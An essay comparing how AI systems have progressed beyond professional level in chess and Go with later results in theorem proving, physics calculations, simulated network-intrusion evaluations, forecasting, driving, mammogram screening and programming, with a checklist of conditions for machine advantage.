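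Some bottlenecks are physical. In a discussion on Understanding AI, one writer imagined a rocket being designed by a million AIs that think 100 times as fast as people. The AIs would finish the design quickly, but somebody would still have to build and test the rocket.

Desk calculators sped up single multiplications far more than whole calculations, because people still had to do the other steps. ENIAC removed this bottleneck by doing all the steps itself. The blog Windows on Theory similarly distinguishes programs for numerical calculation, which still involve a person, from chess and Go engines, which don't need one.

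Bayesian Investor puts this reply in general terms, arguing that σ stops mattering once the scarce tasks no longer need human labour. Much then depends on how fast automation reaches the last tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, when machines take over the last scarce tasks. Bayesian Investor puts growth in their fastest case at 13% a year by 2040 but expects at least 30%, mainly because the blogger expects automation sooner. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

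The bottleneck objection is strong while people still do an essential part of the work. It could weaken quickly, because going from 95% to 99% automation raises the maximum speedup from 20-fold to 100-fold.

### What if people are already near the limit?

Narayanan and Kapoor think there are "relatively few real-world cognitive tasks" at which AI can beat people by as much as it does at chess. In his slides, Narayanan says that people are limited at chess by how much they can compute, so a faster machine can overcome that limit. In medical research the limit is a lack of knowledge, and in writing it is intrinsic to the task.

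Forecasting is a task with an intrinsic limit. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election, and a forecaster's penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. A forecast of 70% has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, and even a perfect judge of the odds can't do better. A forecast of 60% has an average penalty of 0.22, so someone who is ten percentage points off does almost as well.

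Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A 2026 essay, *ai is not normal technology*, says evidence is already refuting both predictions. It cites language models that forecast better than the median member of the public and a study in which GPT-4 usually argued more persuasively than people in debates. Neither result quite tests what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. The essay still put models about 20% behind the best human forecasters, but a team of bots has since statistically tied with a team of professionals, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The next few years should therefore be a fair test. If people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy, the bots' scores should level off near where they are now, and more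 computing power should hardly help.

It is hard to know in advance whether performance on a task can improve. The 70% in the example is the best anyone can do with the information given, and a forecaster who knew more might correctly say 95%. Predictions of protein shapes were stuck at about 40% accuracy until DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%, according to *ai is not normal technology*. The essay treats the 40% as a human limit, although most of those predictions came from earlier computer programs. Still, there was far more room for improvement than people could have inferred from the stalled scores.

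People are also bad at judging how far ahead of them others are. In Yudkowsky's short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a small-town chess player thinks he belongs to a "top tier" in which nobody can be much better than anyone else. When he loses to an international master, he blames luck and proposes that the two of them form a team.

In *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, Newman attributes machines' larger lead in arithmetic than in chess to how well each task suits the brain. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers takes a few million very simple steps, which brains do very badly, while chess also involves recognising patterns, which they do well. Newman sees no evidence that people are close to the limit in science, since evolution didn't shape them for it. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), accepted that prediction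 has real limits but still thought AI could go well beyond people.

Even where AI can't make better decisions than people, it may decide faster and more cheaply, as machines did with arithmetic. Anyone who claims that a task has no room for improvement should therefore specify which measure they mean, such as quality, speed or cost.

### A short checklist

The objections suggest four questions about any task that machines can do at a professional level. Is it quick and easy to score an attempt? Is it quick and easy to practise? Can the task be done better than the best people do it? Can the machine finish the task without waiting for something outside itself?

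| Task | Cheap scoring | Cheap practice | Room above the best people | Few outside bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | yes | not needed, since people wrote the rules | in speed and cost, hardly in accuracy | only once machines did every step |
| Go | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Poker | yes, over many hands | yes | yes, though luck hides it | yes |
| Proving theorems | yes, if a computer can check the proof | yes | yes | mostly |
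| Driving | no, because serious crashes are rare | only partly | some, mainly in safety | no |

The first three rows can't test the checklist, because their outcomes helped to suggest the questions. The last two are more useful.

Proving theorems looks much more like Go than like most office work. Varoquaux describes how a language model can suggest steps while a separate program rejects the invalid ones, which provides a reward for training. DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 using this kind of method. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Long-unsolved problems also show that it was possible to do better than the best mathematicians. But checking a proof doesn't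 establish whether the theorem was worth proving, so judging a theorem's worth scores worse on the checklist.

Driving lacks almost all the conditions that helped machines surpass people at games and arithmetic. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a driverless car would need to go about 300 million miles without one to show with reasonable confidence that it was safer. Rain, roadworks and regulators all affect how soon it can drive those miles. Machines also have less room to outperform people, since even a perfect driver can't cross a city much faster than traffic allows, and other people's cars may still hit it.

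## What has happened in other kinds of work?

Since 2025, AI models have reached professional level at several kinds of work outside games. Most of these have only a few months of later results, compared with decades for chess. In mathematics, models went from modest research results to solving the best-known open problem in about a year.

### Mathematics

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. DeepMind announced its score in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025). The olympiad is for school students, so a gold medal is still below professional level.

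Research problems are a better test of that. In work published in November 2025, mathematicians tried Google's AlphaEvolve on 67 of them. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, said an expert in the right area might have found any one of the results. That puts each result at roughly professional level, though few people are experts in so many areas.

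| Date | Result | Years the problem had been open |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Gold-medal scores at the olympiad | – |
| November 2025 | Small improvements on 23 of 67 research problems | varied |
| May 2026 | Disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture | 80 |
| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes problem, with an outside force | about 90 |
| October 2026 | Several hundred smaller results | varied |
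| November 2026 | Navier–Stokes without an outside force | about 90 |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | 167 |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could show whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents showed that a flow can blow up. On 1 September, the company set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few easier ones. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems, gave them that solution and passed the most useful ideas from group to group. About 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours after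 the start.

If all 10,000 had worked the whole time, they would have put in 880,000 hours, which would take one person 440 years of full-time work. An OpenAI researcher quoted in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* said the computing cost several million dollars, which is more than the prize.

The agents also built on a human strategy. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already made similar equations blow up by combining an infinite series of solutions, but their method needed an outside force that wasn't smooth. The remaining step was to do this with a smooth force. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who was working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, appears to have suggested that OpenAI also benefited from the pair's unpublished work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of it, but can't rule out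 that data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that a fluid can blow up with no outside force, which is a stronger result. Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they also relied heavily on AI.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about a function whose zeros (the inputs that make it equal zero) determine how the prime numbers are spread out. The hypothesis is that all of these zeros lie on a single line, except for a simple set that mathematicians already understood.

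An unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the summer of 2026 and failed, but it raised the share of zeros proved to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through that proof.

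Alpöge released a full proof, which he had found with Claude, on 20 November, about three months after Anthropic described the failed attempt. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof, and two programs confirmed that the theorem it proves is the standard statement of the hypothesis, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof took 167 years to find but only one day to check, an extreme case of the easy scoring that helped programs learn Go.

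Understanding the proof will take much longer. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no paper because written versions came to more than 250,000 pages. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has begun a readable guide with help from three AI systems. His page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) explains that the 265-page draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements without proving any of them outright.

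### How large is the lead in mathematics?

Models can now prove theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Nobody can measure the lead, because models and mathematicians don't play matches or share a rating list. The conditions were very unequal, since the models put 440 years of work into one problem in under four days, which no group of mathematicians has ever done. But running 10,000 copies at once is a real advantage, as it was for AlphaGo Zero.

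People still had a large part in the most difficult result. In an article that Torres summarises, Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. In this respect, mathematics in late 2026 looks like chess around 2005, when a person with engines could still beat an engine alone. That stage lasted roughly a decade in chess, but it may be shorter in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

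Mathematicians have compared these developments to events in the history of games. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) notes that Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes result a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, by the mathematics writer Yates (2026), suggests that the Riemann proof is mathematics' move 37. Neither comparison fits perfectly. Deep Blue barely beat Kasparov, while nobody had come close to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Commentators understood move 37 about a hundred moves later, once they could see what the stone was for.

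A more basic objection is that a proof nobody can follow isn't worth much. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that people have to be able to share a proof and learn from it. They question the value of the result, not whether the hypothesis is true. Go professionals similarly complain about copying moves they can't explain, but in Go a good move wins the game whether or not anyone understands it. Mathematicians often care more about the ideas in a proof than about the theorem. Models therefore have a clear lead at finding proofs, but their lead in the rest of mathematics is much less certain.

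### Calculations in theoretical physics

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for the hardest unpublished problems they could supply with answers that were easy to check but hard to guess. They collected 50 problems, on subjects ranging from fluid flow to black holes. One adapts a published black-hole calculation from five dimensions to four. An author of the original paper needed about a day to solve it, and the researchers estimate that other experts would have needed several days.

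OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Without internet access it got 92%, and so did Claude Opus 5.5. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model anyone can download, got 54% with internet access and 50% without. The researchers first marked several correct answers wrong because the physicists' own solutions contained errors.

If a physicist's day is worth $500, the model did the same work for less than a hundredth of the price. This test can't measure how far ahead the model is in accuracy, because a score of 98% leaves almost no room above it. A 100–0 match between Go programs likewise can't show how much stronger the winner is. Chandra and colleagues think that some models may already be better than the best researchers at concrete calculations.

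Yet no AI agent has made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues point out that calculation comes late in the work, after someone has built a theory, asked a good question about it and turned that question into something that can be calculated. This may also explain why AI has progressed faster in mathematics. Mathematicians had stated the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem as exact questions long before anyone used AI to work on them.

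### Breaking into computer networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated company networks on their own. An attack on its first network, called The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from a first look around to full control. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step hacking exercise, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level exercises in single hacking skills. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

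The Decoder reported in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the network. A newer version of Mythos Preview then doubled the earlier success rate and completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. By December the institute was using Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

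| Network | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra also solved Zero Energy in every run it completed, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, and that its median run cost $168. Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but even that rate would be a very large change in eight months.

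The institute also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and later models exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

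The tests were easier than real attacks in some ways. The developers' safeguards were off, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start of the Zero Energy test, and no security team was watching either network. A real attack is normally like a chess game, with an opponent, but these tests were more like chess problems. The models have clearly reached professional level at finding a way through an undefended network, and they do it quickly and cheaply. We don't know how well they would do against good defenders.

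### Forecasting

Forecasting is the best current test of whether machines keep improving after they match people, because both regularly answer the same questions. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in spring 2025. A year later their lead had almost disappeared. On questions from May to August 2026 it was 0.26 points, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's summer results.

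Metaculus normally bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. On that scale, a lead of 20 points means if the bots gave an event 50%, the professionals typically gave it about 61%. A lead of 0.26 points corresponds to 50.1%.

Bots gained about 20 points between spring 2025 and spring 2026. At that pace, they should have been several points ahead of professionals by the summer, but the two were still level. A limit on how well anyone can predict events would produce this pattern. So would random variation, since one season is short and the comparison probably can't detect a difference of a few points. Professionals may also have started to consult the same models, which would keep the two sides close.

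AI systems did better in a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and programs. In September 2026 they took the top two places, and no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). But a single contest involves a lot of luck, and the best of many entrants will usually have had some. For now, the machines have no reliable lead over the best forecasters. If they follow the pattern of chess and Go, the bot team should pull clearly ahead within the next year or two.

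### Driving

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gives more than half a million rides a week. It analyzed over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over the same distance, as Fortune reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

That is a wide lead over the average driver, but the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The lead over a careful taxi driver must be smaller. The record is also too short to show much about deaths, because human drivers would be expected to have only two or three fatal crashes over the same distance.

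On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, and one of the faults still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

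Both records can be true, for much the same reason that KataGo can beat any professional and lose to an amateur who knows the ring attack. A car can be very safe on an average mile and still do something in an unusual situation that almost no licensed driver would do. A strange loss in Go affects only one game, but a regulator will take driverless cars off a whole class of road because of a handful of mistakes, so the worst cases matter much more for how widely people can use the cars.

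### Reading mammograms

A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report these results:

| | Two radiologists | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share missed at screening | 26.2% | 19.5% |

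False alarms did not increase. Interim results had also shown a 44% cut in the work of reading the images, according to the cancer news site ecancer.

The share of cancers missed fell by about a quarter, but this probably overstates the benefit. Cancers diagnosed between screenings fell by only 12%, which could be due to chance. Both figures can be right only if screening found about 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group. Some of those may have been slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm.

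The trial tested radiologists working with AI, so it doesn't show whether the program alone would have done better than they did. The lead is also narrow compared with the machines' lead in chess or Go, and it can't grow much, because even perfect screening would find only about a quarter more cancers than AI-supported radiologists already do. The saving in working time has more room to grow, as it did in arithmetic.

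### More code, but not much more software

Programming gives the best evidence so far about whether a large gain on one task leads to a similar gain in finished work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled. The share that the company later reversed did not rise, so the extra changes don't seem to have been obviously worse.

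The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

| Stage of the work | Increase with AI |
|---|---|
| Pull requests, at one company | about 100% |
| Coding activity | up to 180% |
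| Software releases | 30% |

The two studies are consistent, because a pull request is only a step towards a release. Developers told to produce twice as many pull requests can also do it by splitting their work into smaller ones, so a doubling at that company is weaker evidence than it looks.

Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what the second study implies. A 180% increase would make coding 2.8 times as fast. If the whole job became only 1.3 times as fast, coding must have originally taken about 36% of the time. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56% if the rest of the job stayed the same. This is a simplification, because "up to 180%" is the largest increase, not the average, and some of the extra code may have improved existing software instead of going into new releases.

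Desk calculators had a similarly limited effect on whole calculations until ENIAC took over the other steps. The limit in programming may not last either, because AI agents can already do some of the testing and reviewing that now holds up releases. Mathematics may be heading for the same bottleneck, because somebody still has to read the new papers. About half of them now disclose some use of AI, according to Quanta Magazine.

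### The falling cost of a result

Chess machines got cheaper as they got stronger, and AI models are now getting cheaper much faster. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or halving roughly every three and a quarter months. In the fastest decade Nordhaus found for ordinary computing, the cost of a calculation halved every 11 months.

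Some results have become cheaper even faster. Scoring 75% on a test of doctorate-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and four hundredths of a cent, or 750 times less, under 18 months later. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

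Twelve years after Deep Blue, a phone played chess at grandmaster level while searching a ten-thousandth as many positions. If costs fell 13-fold each year, they would fall by a factor of 10,000 in about three years and seven months. At that pace, a proof that cost $3 million in 2026 would cost about $300 in 2030.

These figures cover results that models can already achieve, not the cost of achieving something new. The estimate also relies on benchmarks, which are easier to score than most work. But a machine that has only just matched a professional will soon cost less than the professional. Even in forecasting, where the best people may be close to the limit, it could soon produce thousands of equally good forecasts for the price of one.

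### Which cases look most like chess and Go?

In chess and Go, programs matched professionals, kept improving at about the same pace or faster, and eventually, without human help, far surpassed the best people. The table ranks the six tasks by how closely they have followed that path so far. The dates for reaching professional level are approximate.

| Task | Professional level | What came next | Lead over people now |
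|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | November 2025 | solutions to famous open problems within a year | wide, though an expert guided the most difficult proof |
| Breaking into networks | April 2026, without defenders | success on a much harder network within eight months | wide in speed and cost, unknown against defenders |
| Physics calculations | by October 2026 | too early to know | wide in cost, close to the limit in accuracy |
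| Forecasting | spring 2026 | still level that summer | none that is reliable |
| Driving | mid-2020s, on city streets | far fewer injury crashes, but a ban from California's freeways | wide over the average driver in safety, absent on freeways |
| Reading mammograms | not shown for AI alone | better detection by radiologists with AI | narrow, and only as a team |

The three tasks at the top are the ones where a computer can easily practise and score its attempts, as in the games. This fits the checklist, but it also partly reflects what people have measured. A test with clear answers is much easier to run than a trial with 106,000 women, so quick successes are likely to show up first in tasks that have such tests.

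The order could also change soon. Network security would move down if models failed against live defenders, and physics would move up if an agent made a real discovery. Forecasting could move in either direction. A change there should be easy to see, because it is the only one of the six where people and machines regularly compete on the same questions.
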